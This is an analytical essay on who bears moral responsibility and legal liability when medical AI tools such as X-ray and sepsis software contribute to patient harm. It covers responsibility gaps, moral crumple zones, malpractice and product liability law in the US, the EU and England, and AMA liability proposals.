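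People also owe each other explanations when no one is accused of wrongdoing. There is a moral accountability gap when they can't provide those explanations. For example, a doctor might not be able to tell a patient why a diagnostic tool reached its diagnosis. The doctor can still explain why she relied on the tool, perhaps because it is right for nine in ten patients with similar symptoms. This answer is honest and sometimes sufficient, but it doesn't tell the patient what in their own body or history led to the diagnosis.

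Public accountability is the duty of officials to justify their conduct to a forum such as a parliament or a court. Software moves discretion from the official who meets the citizen to programmers and data analysts, who often work for a private company. Some American states, for example, show prescribers NarxCare's opioid scores. If a legislator asks why seeing several doctors should raise a patient's score, the state official has to defend a choice made by NarxCare's developer, Bamboo Health. The company says its clients can see the inputs and weights, so the official could describe the formula, but she might still not know why the company chose it.

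The fourth kind, active responsibility, is the duty to prevent harm. Some people do not realise they have this duty. For example, a manager at a software company may believe that only the hospital is responsible for safe use. Others know their duty but lack the skill, motivation or support to fulfil it, like a nurse who knows she should check every sepsis alarm but has had little training and is under pressure to move patients through quickly.

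Closing one responsibility gap can leave the others open. A heat map might help a doctor explain an output without giving anyone a reason to test the software, and a compensation scheme could pay the family without anyone telling them what happened. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore propose designing whole systems for meaningful human control. Their tracing condition requires someone who both understands the system and accepts responsibility for it. This condition applies most directly to active responsibility, and it would not guarantee that somebody deserves blame for each error.

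### The deflationary view

Sparrow and Hatherley (2019), in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, doubt that medical AI creates a gap at all. Doctors constantly act under uncertainty. If a patient dies because a cancer did not respond to a drug, people ask whether the choice of drug was justified by what the doctor knew. They can ask the same about her decision to rely on an AI tool. On this view:

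- The designer answers for the tool's design and performance.
- The physician and the institution usually share responsibility for using it.
- The treating physician answers for acting on the output.

After a patient is harmed, one checks whether anyone involved failed in their obligations. Sometimes nobody did, and the harm is then like an allergic reaction that nobody could have anticipated. It is terrible for the patient, but there is no gap in responsibility, because nobody is to blame. Sparrow and Hatherley think a real gap would require a machine that had something like agency and so bore part of the responsibility, and they do not expect such a system.

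The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016) accept that responsibility gaps exist but deny that they are always a problem. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. Society tolerates this as long as engineers have made the risk to each person as low as technologically feasible.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this comes close to assuming what is in dispute. Engineers broadly agree on what reasonable care for a bridge involves, but there is much less agreement about AI. In the 2023 survey of American hospitals, about four in ten of those using predictive models had not evaluated the models' accuracy on local data. On the deflationary view, we cannot decide whether these hospitals were careless or doing what was normal at the time until somebody sets a standard. That is a serious limitation today, but it is also a reason to set standards,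 which should close many of the apparent gaps.

### Sharing responsibility that nobody strictly deserves

Lang and colleagues defend the opposite view with a hypothetical case. A radiologist suspects that a tumour is malignant, but an AI tool with a better record than his classifies it as benign with high confidence. He has disagreed with the tool several times before and been wrong, so he defers to it and does not recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies.

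One way to deny that there is a responsibility gap is to blame whoever chose to rely on the tool. Ezio Di Nucci argues that people who delegate a task stay responsible for the outcome. On his view, a hospital that uses software to run a lottery for scarce treatment is as responsible for the result as if its staff had thrown darts at a board. Lang and colleagues answer that the hospital had already decided to hold a lottery and used the software only to run it, whereas the radiologist was trying to combine his judgement with the tool's. They think it would be odd to blame him alone for a joint judgement merely because software cannot be blamed.

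On one view, opaque tools interfere with four duties, which should be divided among the people involved. Developers should take responsibility for anticipating a tool's errors and preventing them from recurring. Clinicians and their institutions should take responsibility for explaining its recommendations and answering to patients who are harmed. Everyone would accept their part voluntarily, even if they did nothing blameworthy. The justification is that they all chose a tool knowing that it would make errors nobody could trace. Refusing to accept responsibility would be wrong on this view, but not blameworthy.

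The division is sensible, since each duty goes to those best placed to perform it. But Lang and colleagues exaggerate how far opacity prevents correction. They mention a New York hospital that introduced a new discharge policy and more checklists after discharging a 12-year-old boy in 2012, shortly before he died of sepsis. They argue that nobody could learn from an opaque tool's error in this way, because nobody can find its cause. But a developer who doesn't know why the software missed a particular tumour could add more images of abnormal hila to the training data and test whether it misses fewer of them. A hospital without this knowledge could also offer a CT scan to every patient whose cough persists after a clear X-ray.

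It is also unclear what a voluntary arrangement would achieve. Lang and colleagues draw on Maximilian Kiener's idea that someone can take on responsibility by saying "it was my fault". A doctor who says this when she did nothing wrong could mislead a family about the cause of a death. If the company does not say it too, the responsibility is not shared.

### Following the power to prevent harm

Another approach would assign responsibility according to who could have prevented the harm. The Irish Times (2023) reported Matthias's view that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple. Abulibdeh and colleagues similarly ask for liability to move from clinicians to the organisations that build and deploy the tools.

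The missed tumour shows the appeal of assigning responsibility according to power. If Dr A had been more careful, one patient would have benefited, but if the developer had corrected the fault, patients in every hospital using the software would have benefited. Power is a good reason to give someone a duty but a weaker reason to blame them afterwards, because a powerful company may have had no way of knowing about a fault. The company also does not always have the relevant power, since only the hospital could have tested the tool on its own patients, and only the GP could have asked again about the cough.

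### The moral crumple zone

People who find nobody to blame may settle for a scapegoat. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes one way this happens, drawing on high-profile accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage of them. Elish calls a person a "moral crumple zone" when they are blamed for an event despite having had limited control over the system that produced it. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, explains that a car's crumple zone protects the driver by taking the force of a crash, whereas the human operator protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame.

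A responsibility gap exists when nobody deserves the blame for a harm. A moral crumple zone is the opposite problem, in which someone gets more blame than she deserves and others who deserve blame may escape it.

Parts of medicine fit Elish's description well. At Michigan's threshold, the second Epic sepsis model raised 35 alarms for each case it caught. If a nurse dismisses the alarm that mattered, her name is on the record, while the people who set the threshold and the staffing level are not at the bedside. If the incident report records her mistake but not the alarm rate, she becomes the crumple zone and takes the blame for an error that their decisions may have contributed to.

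Dr A fits less well, because a radiologist can look at the same image as the software and reach a different conclusion. Dr A could therefore fairly take some of the blame for a careless reading. Blaming Dr A would become unfair if investigators never asked about the choice of tool or the time available for each X-ray.

The disputes over insurance also show that blame can extend beyond the person closest to the decision. Doctors signed the denials at Cigna, and UnitedHealth says that only its doctors refuse coverage, yet journalists and plaintiffs have mainly accused the companies. The person closest to the decision may be more likely to take the blame in a hospital, where an error looks like an individual lapse and outsiders do not see the pattern. Researchers could test this by giving investigators identical accounts of a missed tumour, with and without details of the software, and comparing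 whom they blame. The liability sink, the legal counterpart, depends on rules about who pays, and the party that pays may not be the one blamed.

### Following a tool that is usually right

Several philosophers would say that a radiologist who defers to a more accurate tool has done his duty. Sparrow and Hatherley hold that doctors must defer to machines whenever this leads to better outcomes. Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, likewise argues that doctors would have an epistemic obligation to defer to a system that surpassed them, or to align their judgements with it. If doctors are required to defer, it would be unfair to blame them for doing so.

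But a tool can be more accurate than a radiologist and still leave a large risk when they disagree. Suppose they each classify 1,000 tumours as benign or malignant:

| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist right | 800 | 50 |
| Radiologist wrong | 100 | 50 |

The tool is right 900 times and the radiologist 850 times. They disagree about 150 tumours, and the tool is right in 100 of these cases. If he always accepted the tool's answer, he would make 100 errors instead of 150, so he has good reason to believe the tool when they disagree.

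If the same proportions hold when he suspects cancer and the tool calls the tumour benign, the chance of cancer is one in three. A biopsy has risks, but hardly any doctor would skip one at those odds. He should accept that the tool is probably right and recommend the biopsy anyway. If the tool were right in 99 of 100 such disagreements, leaving the tumour alone could be reasonable, and he would not be to blame for the rare case in which it proved cancerous.

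Lang and colleagues consider the objection that the radiologist gave in too quickly. They ask what else anyone could expect of him if he knew that the tool was more accurate and could not find out why it disagreed. He could have ordered the biopsy, so their case is a convincing example of blameless deference only if the tool's confidence meant that the remaining risk was very small.

The radiologist's blame also depends on what he knew about these odds and why he did not know more. Under the knowledge condition, which Mishra applies to clinicians, a doctor is blameworthy only if she is aware of the likely consequences of relying on the tool and of the alternatives, or is at fault for not being aware. In practice, being aware of these things means having a reasonable idea of how accurate the tool is for patients like this one, how her own accuracy compares, and how much weight to give an output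 she disagrees with. A doctor who uses a tool for diagnosing children on an older patient may be mistaken about how accurate it is for that patient.

Ignorance is usually a doctor's own fault if it goes back to an earlier failing, such as skipping a training session. The philosopher Holly Smith calls such a failing a "benighting act". But the doctor may have skipped the session because she did not realise it mattered, which raises the question of whether that ignorance was her fault too. Some philosophers think she is culpable only if the chain leads back to something she knew was wrong at the time. Since people seldom act against their own better judgement, this view would excuse almost everybody. Others think ignorance is culpable when it comes from overconfidence, laziness or a similar vice, whether or not the person noticed the vice.

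A more practical test, which Mishra finds plausible, is whether the doctor could reasonably have foreseen the harm. He adds that blame should decrease when the necessary knowledge is hard to acquire. Most doctors, for instance, are not trained to judge a validation study of a machine-learning model. If the hospital had told Dr A that the software often missed an abnormal hilum, relying on an all-clear for that area would be hard to excuse. If nobody had told Dr A, most of the blame for that ignorance would belong to those who had the figures or should have asked for them.

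Lang and colleagues use the idea of a benighting act more broadly. They argue that adopting an opaque tool always makes people culpably ignorant of the reasons for its errors, while refusing one leaves them with human error and bias. But if every available choice is a benighting act, the idea no longer helps decide which doctor deserves blame.

Automation bias complicates the test of foreseeability. In the mammography experiment, even very experienced radiologists chose the correct category less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. It seems unfair to blame one radiologist harshly for a mistake that most of her colleagues would also make, although a common habit can still be a bad one. Her hospital has less of an excuse, because it can foresee from the research that some of its radiologists will follow wrong outputs, and it can arrange the work accordingly.

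Mishra also describes a puzzle about a doctor who overrules a tool exactly as accurate as she is, after which the patient comes to harm. She acts on instinct, without thinking about how to handle such disagreements, which seems careless. But philosophers who study disagreement are divided on whether she should move towards the tool's opinion, and some who think she may stand firm appeal to the same instinct. It is therefore hard to say that she should have known better.

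Mishra does not solve the puzzle, but he suggests elsewhere that researchers could test which way of using a tool produces the fewest errors. A hospital could turn the results into a rule for when the doctor and the tool disagree, covering when to order another test and which of the two to follow. A doctor who ignored such a rule without a good reason would be much easier to blame than one whose hospital had given her no rule.

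## Who is legally liable for the harm

A judge could also measure a doctor's conduct against the hospital's rule for disagreements between a doctor and a tool. The family of the man with the cough would have to decide whom to sue, and what they had to prove would depend on their choice.

| Whom they sue | What they must prove |
|---|---|
| The clinician, for negligence | The clinician fell below the standard of a competent professional, and this caused the harm |
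| The hospital, for an employee's negligence (vicarious liability) | The same, and that the clinician was acting as its employee |
| The hospital, for its own negligence | The hospital was careless, for instance in choosing or monitoring the tool, and this caused the harm |
| The developer, under product liability | The tool is a product and was defective, and the defect caused the harm |

Liability rules also affect how careful people are. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that whoever could have avoided an accident most cheaply should generally bear its cost, because that party then has a reason to prevent the next one. The American Medical Association (AMA) takes a similar view of AI. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) reports that the AMA wants accountability to fall on the party best placed to understand a tool's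 risks and prevent harm.

### Suing the radiologist

Dr A owed the patient a duty of care, so the family would first have to show that Dr A breached it. Under the English test, which goes back to *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have acted the same way, provided their view stands up to logical analysis. The later review, which found that the X-ray should have led to more tests, is strong evidence against Dr A. It is not conclusive, because anyone who knows that a patient had cancer will find the shadow more easily.

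The AI's clear result would be a weak defence for Dr A. NHS Resolution tells clinicians to always check AI results, so Dr A could not treat the result as a reason to look less carefully. It would help the defence only if responsible radiologists do rely on such results. Even then, a judge might ask whether it is logical to rely on a tool without knowing how many tumours it misses.

Causation could be harder to prove than carelessness. English courts ask whether the patient would more likely than not have done better with proper care. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's careless delay had cut a man's chance of a cure from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords refused to compensate him for the lost chance because he would probably not have been cured even with prompt treatment. So if prompt treatment would have given the man with the cough a 40% chance of a cure, his family would recover nothing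 for that lost chance, though they might still get something for additional pain or lost months of life. If the chance had been 60%, they could recover in full. Many American states do award a share of the damages for a lost chance.

The GP is another possible defendant, if a competent GP would have asked for a CT scan once the reflux treatment had failed.

### Why standard care is the safe choice

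*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) sets out when an American doctor would probably be liable for following or rejecting AI advice. Standard care means what competent doctors ordinarily do.

| AI advice | Doctor follows it | Doctor rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard care, and right | Good outcome, no liability | Patient harmed, doctor liable |
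| Standard care, but wrong | Patient harmed, no liability | Good outcome, no liability |
| Unusual care, and right | Good outcome, no liability | Patient harmed, no liability |
| Unusual care, and wrong | Patient harmed, doctor liable | Good outcome, no liability |

The doctor is liable in only two of the eight cases, and in both she departed from standard care. If she always gives standard care, she avoids liability whatever the tool recommends.

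Suppose a tool recommends an unusual dose for 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. A doctor who always follows it harms 20 patients, who can sue her. A doctor who always ignores it harms 80 but is legally safer, because none of them has a good claim. Price and colleagues concluded that doctors have an incentive to use AI to confirm what they would have done anyway, which wastes much of what a better tool could offer.

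This incentive could weaken or reverse as practice changes. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) notes that the standard of care may come to include AI, in which case a doctor could be negligent for ignoring a good tool. Ridley's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* reports that Price and colleagues think doctors can influence how liability develops, for example by learning when to apply an algorithm and how much to trust it.

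The table suits a drug dose better than an X-ray, since a "clear" result is not advice to do anything unusual. But if standard care required a CT scan for a patient with a prominent hilum and a long cough, Dr A departed from it by accepting the "clear" result and so belongs in the bottom row, among the doctors who are liable.

### How lay jurors judge doctors who use AI

Juries decide many American malpractice trials, and they may not reason as the table assumes. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this with a representative sample of 2,000 American adults. Each read about a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. An AI tool had recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants judged whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

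Participants judged doctors more favourably for giving standard care, as expected from the table, but also for following the AI. When the tool recommended unusual care, a doctor who rejected the advice and gave standard care was no better protected from liability than one who followed it. Jurors may therefore discourage good but unusual treatment less than Price and colleagues feared.

Bernstein and colleagues (2025) studied a situation much closer to Dr A's. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, 1,334 American adults read about a radiologist whom a patient was suing for missing either a brain bleed or a cancer. The researchers varied what participants learned about AI and recorded how many sided with the patient:

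| What participants read | Missed brain bleed | Missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also found nothing | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Dr A's case is in the middle row. The software's agreement with the radiologist made little difference, and nearly two thirds of participants in the cancer version still sided with the patient. Markedly more sided with the patient when the radiologist had overruled a correct flag.

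This gives radiologists a reason to order another test after every flag, however poor the tool is. Developers also have a reason to set a low alarm threshold, because a tool that flags almost everything seldom misses a tumour, and the radiologist has to justify dismissing any flag.

Information about error rates changed some of these judgements. When participants learned that half of the tool's flags were false alarms, the share siding with the patient in the brain-bleed case fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. When the tool had found nothing, the share fell from 50.0% to 34.0% after participants learned that only 1% of its all-clear results were wrong. The effects in the cancer version were smaller.

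The first figure is fair evidence for a radiologist, but the second could mislead a jury. A tool that never flagged anyone in Maiter's comparison would be wrong in just 1.4% of its clear outputs. A judge who admits such a figure should make sure jurors also learn how common the disease is.

In both experiments, people answered alone and online, whereas real jurors hear experts and opposing lawyers and then have to agree with one another. English judges normally decide clinical negligence cases without a jury, so the results do not apply directly to Dr A.

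### Suing the hospital

If Dr A was an employee, the hospital is vicariously liable for Dr A's negligence even if its managers did nothing wrong. NHS trusts are liable for their staff in this way, and a state scheme run by NHS Resolution meets the cost. A similar scheme has covered GPs' NHS work since 2019. An NHS doctor who makes a mistake therefore rarely pays the patient personally, though she may still face a complaint, an investigation by her regulator and considerable distress. Doctors in private practice, and many in the United States, rely on their own insurance or a defence organisation.

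Vicarious liability puts the cost on an organisation that can change thresholds and staffing, which Calabresi would probably welcome. But the family must still prove that an individual was negligent. If most competent radiologists would have missed the tumour in the same working conditions, Dr A may not have been negligent, in which case the vicarious claim would fail too.

The family could then argue that the hospital itself was careless. Becker's Hospital Review mentions unsafe deployment, weak training and failure to monitor as grounds for what American lawyers call corporate negligence. A judge would compare the hospital with a reasonable one, which is difficult while practice varies so much. In England, the family's case would be stronger if the hospital had installed the software after NICE advised against using it for clinical decisions.

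They would also have to show that Dr A would probably have found the tumour without the software. The mammography study from Nottingham suggests that the probability could be close to 50%. Of the cancers that the tool had missed, a typical reader missed about 29% unaided and 61% with the tool. If readers would have missed the same 29% in either case, the tool accounts for 32 of every 61 misses, or 52%. That is barely more likely than not, and the hospital's lawyers would have good grounds to challenge it because it comes from ten people reading mammograms.

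According to Becker's Hospital Review, courts cannot determine causation without knowing which version of the software ran and what it returned, so someone must have kept the output.

### Suing the developer

A patient can win a product liability claim without proving that the developer was careless, but must prove that the tool was defective. One missed tumour would not prove a defect, because even the best tools miss some. A patient would have a much stronger case against the developer of the least sensitive tool in Maiter's comparison, which found about a quarter as many cancers as the most sensitive one.

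Many American states also expect the patient to show that a reasonable alternative design was available. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor quoted by Medical Brief, thinks patients will struggle to show this, to get information about how a tool works, and to prove that it caused the outcome. American makers of drugs and devices can also usually meet their duty to warn patients by warning the doctor. If the X-ray software's instructions had mentioned its weakness around the hilum, the dispute would shift back to the hospital and Dr A.

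In May 2023, the Alabama Supreme Court considered a software company's liability in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* (published by Justia). The claims were for negligence and fraud rather than product liability, and the software appears to have applied fixed screening rules. The case still raises the question of who is responsible for an output that a doctor was supposed to interpret.

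Joshua Sampson was 29 when he visited a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, in August 2015. His father had died of a congenital heart defect the year before, and Sampson wanted to know whether he had inherited it. The clinic ran a series of tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose software classified each result as normal or abnormal. The software classified the ultrasound measurements of his left ventricle as normal. One of the clinic's doctors testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound images before Sampson died. According to his mother, a nurse practitioner told him in September that he had a clean bill of health. He collapsed and died 17 days later from an inherited disease of the heart muscle.

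His widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two doctors. HeartWise relied on its licence agreement, which left the clinic with "final decision-making authority" over patient care. The court used the agreement to divide the responsibilities. HeartWise had to enter the data correctly and have accurate rules for classifying results, while the doctors had to interpret the tests, make a diagnosis and refer the patient if necessary.

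The negligence claim against HeartWise failed because the widow had accused it of the doctors' failures. She had not alleged that HeartWise entered the data wrongly, used inaccurate rules or designed the programme negligently, and she had no expert evidence that it had. Her own cardiologist testified that the programme was meant for people in their fifties, and he criticised the clinic, not HeartWise, for putting a 29-year-old through it.

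The ruling did not settle who, if anyone, was liable for Sampson's death. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that the developer escaped liability because its licence left final decisions to doctors. But the court revived the fraud claim against HeartWise, because a jury could find that its website had helped persuade Sampson to take the tests. It also sent the negligence claims against the clinic and doctors back to the trial court, on the procedural ground that the defendants had never asked for judgment on them.

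A licence term like HeartWise's should not protect a developer whose software is faulty. The family of the man with the cough would have to allege from the start that the software was bad at detecting an enlarged hilum, and find an expert willing to testify to that. They should also keep the developer's advertising.

Later relevant rulings come mainly from outside medicine. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI after her son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, tells Bettelheim that courts around the country are holding companies responsible for the AI systems they design, train and deploy. Developers of medical AI have a defence that a chatbot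 company lacks, because a trained professional usually stands between the output and the patient.

### The EU's new product liability rules

Directive 2024/2853 will soon make developers easier to sue in the EU. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. If a state misses that deadline, patients there generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company until the state passes its own law.

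The directive counts software as a product, including AI that a hospital uses over the internet. The developer is liable for a defect without having been careless, and this includes defects that come from its updates or from a failure to supply necessary ones. The patient still has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but gets help:

- If the claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets.
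- The court must presume a defect if the developer withholds that evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent such harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned.
- If the case is still excessively difficult to prove because of its technical complexity, the patient need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court must then presume it.

The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. Once the AI Act's duties on human oversight apply, a court might also presume that a tool is defective if it does not comply with them.

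The family of the man with the cough could use the disclosure rule to ask for the developer's tests on abnormal hila. If the tests showed that the software missed about half of them and the developer had not told hospitals, the family would have a good argument that the software was less safe than people are entitled to expect. The developer could not reduce what it owed the family by arguing that Dr A was also careless, though it might recover a share from the hospital afterwards. A contract with the hospital could not remove the developer's liability to the family either.

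This puts the cost of a software fault on the company that can correct it for every hospital. But software already on the market stays under the old law unless the developer substantially modifies it. A developer can also avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although states may remove this defence. The defence could matter for opaque tools, but a weakness that shows up in an ordinary test on X-rays is clearly discoverable.

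The directive does not help patients who have to prove negligence by a doctor or hospital. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims in 2022, and announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The proposal would have given claimants access to evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, a presumption of causation. But its preamble excluded harm from a human decision for which the AI had only supplied information or advice, so the withdrawal made very little difference to the family of a patient like the man with the cough.

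Only four countries in a World Health Organization survey of its European region had standards on who is liable for an AI error, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Respondents to the survey, released in November 2025, named legal uncertainty as the main barrier to adopting AI.

### England and the liability sink

In England and Wales, the family would find it much harder to hold the developer liable. *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026) explains that courts have held that software is not a "product" under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts that publishes statements on how existing law applies to new technology, consulted on a draft about AI harms in early 2026, with a final statement due in July. According to the draft, product liability does apply to AI built into a physical product such as a smart fridge. If so, a patient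 could use the Act when faulty software came inside an X-ray machine but not when the hospital had bought identical software separately, a difference that seems hard to justify.

Medical Protection objects to this gap in the paper that the missed tumour case comes from. It warns that a clinician who rejects an appropriate output may face a negligence claim, and one who follows a bad output may become the "liability sink". Tom Lawton and colleagues had used this term in 2024 for a clinician who absorbs liability for faults that others were better placed to prevent.

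Under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, a defendant who pays a patient can recover a share from anyone else who is liable to that patient for the same damage. If the software is not a product, the developer is liable only if somebody proves that the developer was careless. Without that proof, Dr A's side becomes the liability sink and pays everything, even if most of the fault lay in the software.

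Medical Protection has a financial interest in this argument, since it would pay less if developers shared the cost. Its argument about the developer is sound, but it is less accurate about who pays, because the money for NHS work mostly comes from the state schemes. In those cases the institution absorbs the liability. Unlike Dr A, it can at least choose a different tool or demand better terms from the developer.

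The taskforce's draft presents negligence as more promising, because a judge can consider everyone's conduct. Phillips agrees that both a hospital that deployed AI irresponsibly and a manufacturer that made inaccurate claims could be liable in negligence. She doubts that doctors can be expected to assess a tool's safety themselves, and thinks that somebody in the hospital's procurement team must owe the patient some duty to do so. However, the outcomes of negligence claims are hard to predict because there is no body of case law on medical AI. Professional bodies could make them more predictable by publishing guidance, which courts consider when deciding what a reasonable doctor would do. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, plans to review product liability.

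Phillips points out that holding developers strictly liable would also not help a patient harmed by an AI system whose developer is insolvent or based abroad.

### What American doctors want

In the AMA survey of early 2026, physicians ranked clear liability frameworks highest among the regulatory actions that would make them trust and adopt AI. The AMA has since published several proposals. Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* describes one from 13 October on AI agents that perform clinical functions. It would assign accountability according to each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm.

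*Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) reports that a second document, which followed on 29 October, divides responsibility among physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy the tools. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the AMA's reasoning that physicians should not have to stand between AI and patient harm when much of how a tool is built and deployed is outside their control.

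On 9 November, the AMA's House of Delegates went further and adopted a policy of seeking new laws. Bettelheim and NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* report its main demands:

- Physicians should not be liable when an AI product injures a patient although they used it as intended.
- They should not be liable for choosing not to use a tool or for declining to follow its recommendation.
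- The vendor, manufacturer or distributor should be liable when a defective product harms a patient.
- Hospitals, insurers and others who require physicians to use a product should be responsible for harmful errors that result.
- AI companies should have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.

The demand about compulsory use is the easiest to defend, because a doctor whose employer makes her use a tool has no say in the choice, and the employer could have picked a better one. Compulsory insurance would cover claims against a developer that is insolvent.

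The protection for doctors who reject advice is harder to defend if a legislature words it broadly. A narrow version would say only that rejecting an output is not negligent in itself. That is reasonable, because doctors should be free to overrule a bad tool, and fear of legal consequences can make a score hard to ignore, as opioid prescribers have shown. But a broad version could leave some patients with nobody to sue. In LungIMPACT, the software flagged the X-rays of some cancer patients whose radiology reports were normal. A broad law would protect the radiologist in such a case even if they had been careless, and the patient could not blame the software, because its flag was correct. The hospital might also escape liability, since its vicarious liability depends on the radiologist being liable.

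The state bodies that license doctors have taken nearly the opposite position. Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former AMA president, told Law360 that principles from the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) would make the physician solely liable for harm from these tools. Cohen told Law360 that the emphasis on physicians surprised him, and suggested that hospitals should bear some liability if they buy or implement AI poorly. The AMA and FSMB have since held a joint forum on accountability and published its proceedings on 12 November, according to NewsBreak's *AMA and FSMB Release Proceedings on Accountability and Responsibility for AI* (2026).

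### Hospitals, developers and their contracts

Hospitals generally want developers to be responsible for monitoring how their systems perform because, Bettelheim reports, opaque systems make flaws hard to identify. That argument holds for the software's internal workings but not for its results, because only the hospital can see how its own patients fare. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, describes a "standoff" between health systems and the leading AI laboratories over who will control AI agents and be responsible for them. He tells Tanner that the health care provider is currently liable in most states.

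AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the Food and Drug Administration to keep its current methods for evaluating devices that use generative AI, and to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. This position concerns regulation, but it is connected to liability because a developer that does not monitor its product will know less about the product's failures.

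Ehrenfeld told TechNation that many companies and trade associations fear that making users carry all the liability would kill the market for medical AI, because doctors and hospitals would be reluctant to buy. A company confident in its product could attract buyers by offering to cover losses caused by the product's errors.

Much of this is settled in contracts that patients never see. In an indemnity clause, one party promises to cover certain losses of the other. Suppose a jury awards a patient $1 million and finds the developer 70% responsible and the hospital 30%. If the hospital has agreed to indemnify the developer, it pays the full $1 million, and the developer loses its financial reason to correct the fault. Cohen warns that such agreements, and lawsuits over them, can also complicate the patient's case while the parties blame one another. *AMA lays out who should be liable when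 clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA's October framework targets vendors' indemnification clauses.

Even if a law made developers liable, they could use these clauses to avoid that liability unless the legislature also restricted the clauses. Large hospital groups may be able to refuse such terms, but a small practice that needs the software probably has to accept them.

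### An insured developer in Utah

Utah is testing a different arrangement, in which an AI system run by the company Doctronic renews prescriptions under an agreement with the state that suspends some of the usual rules. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the system could renew drugs in that class on its own. Doctronic has obtained malpractice insurance, and Anderson tells Tanner this may be a sign that technology companies are accepting a share of the liability, particularly for partly autonomous tools. He adds that Utah has been considering shared liability.

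Because no doctor approves each renewal, no clinician serves as a liability sink. If the system renewed a warfarin prescription for a patient who had just had a week of diarrhoea, the patient could claim against the insured company that chose which questions the system asks. The company's insurer has a reason to check the error rate before setting a premium, and could charge more or withdraw cover if claims increased.

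How well this insurance works depends on policy terms such as the upper limit and whether software faults are excluded. The test also covers an unusually simple task, because another prescriber has already chosen the drug. For the missed tumour, an insurer would first have to work out how much the software, the hospital's threshold and Dr A each contributed to the risk. Nobody yet has the claims data to price these contributions separately.
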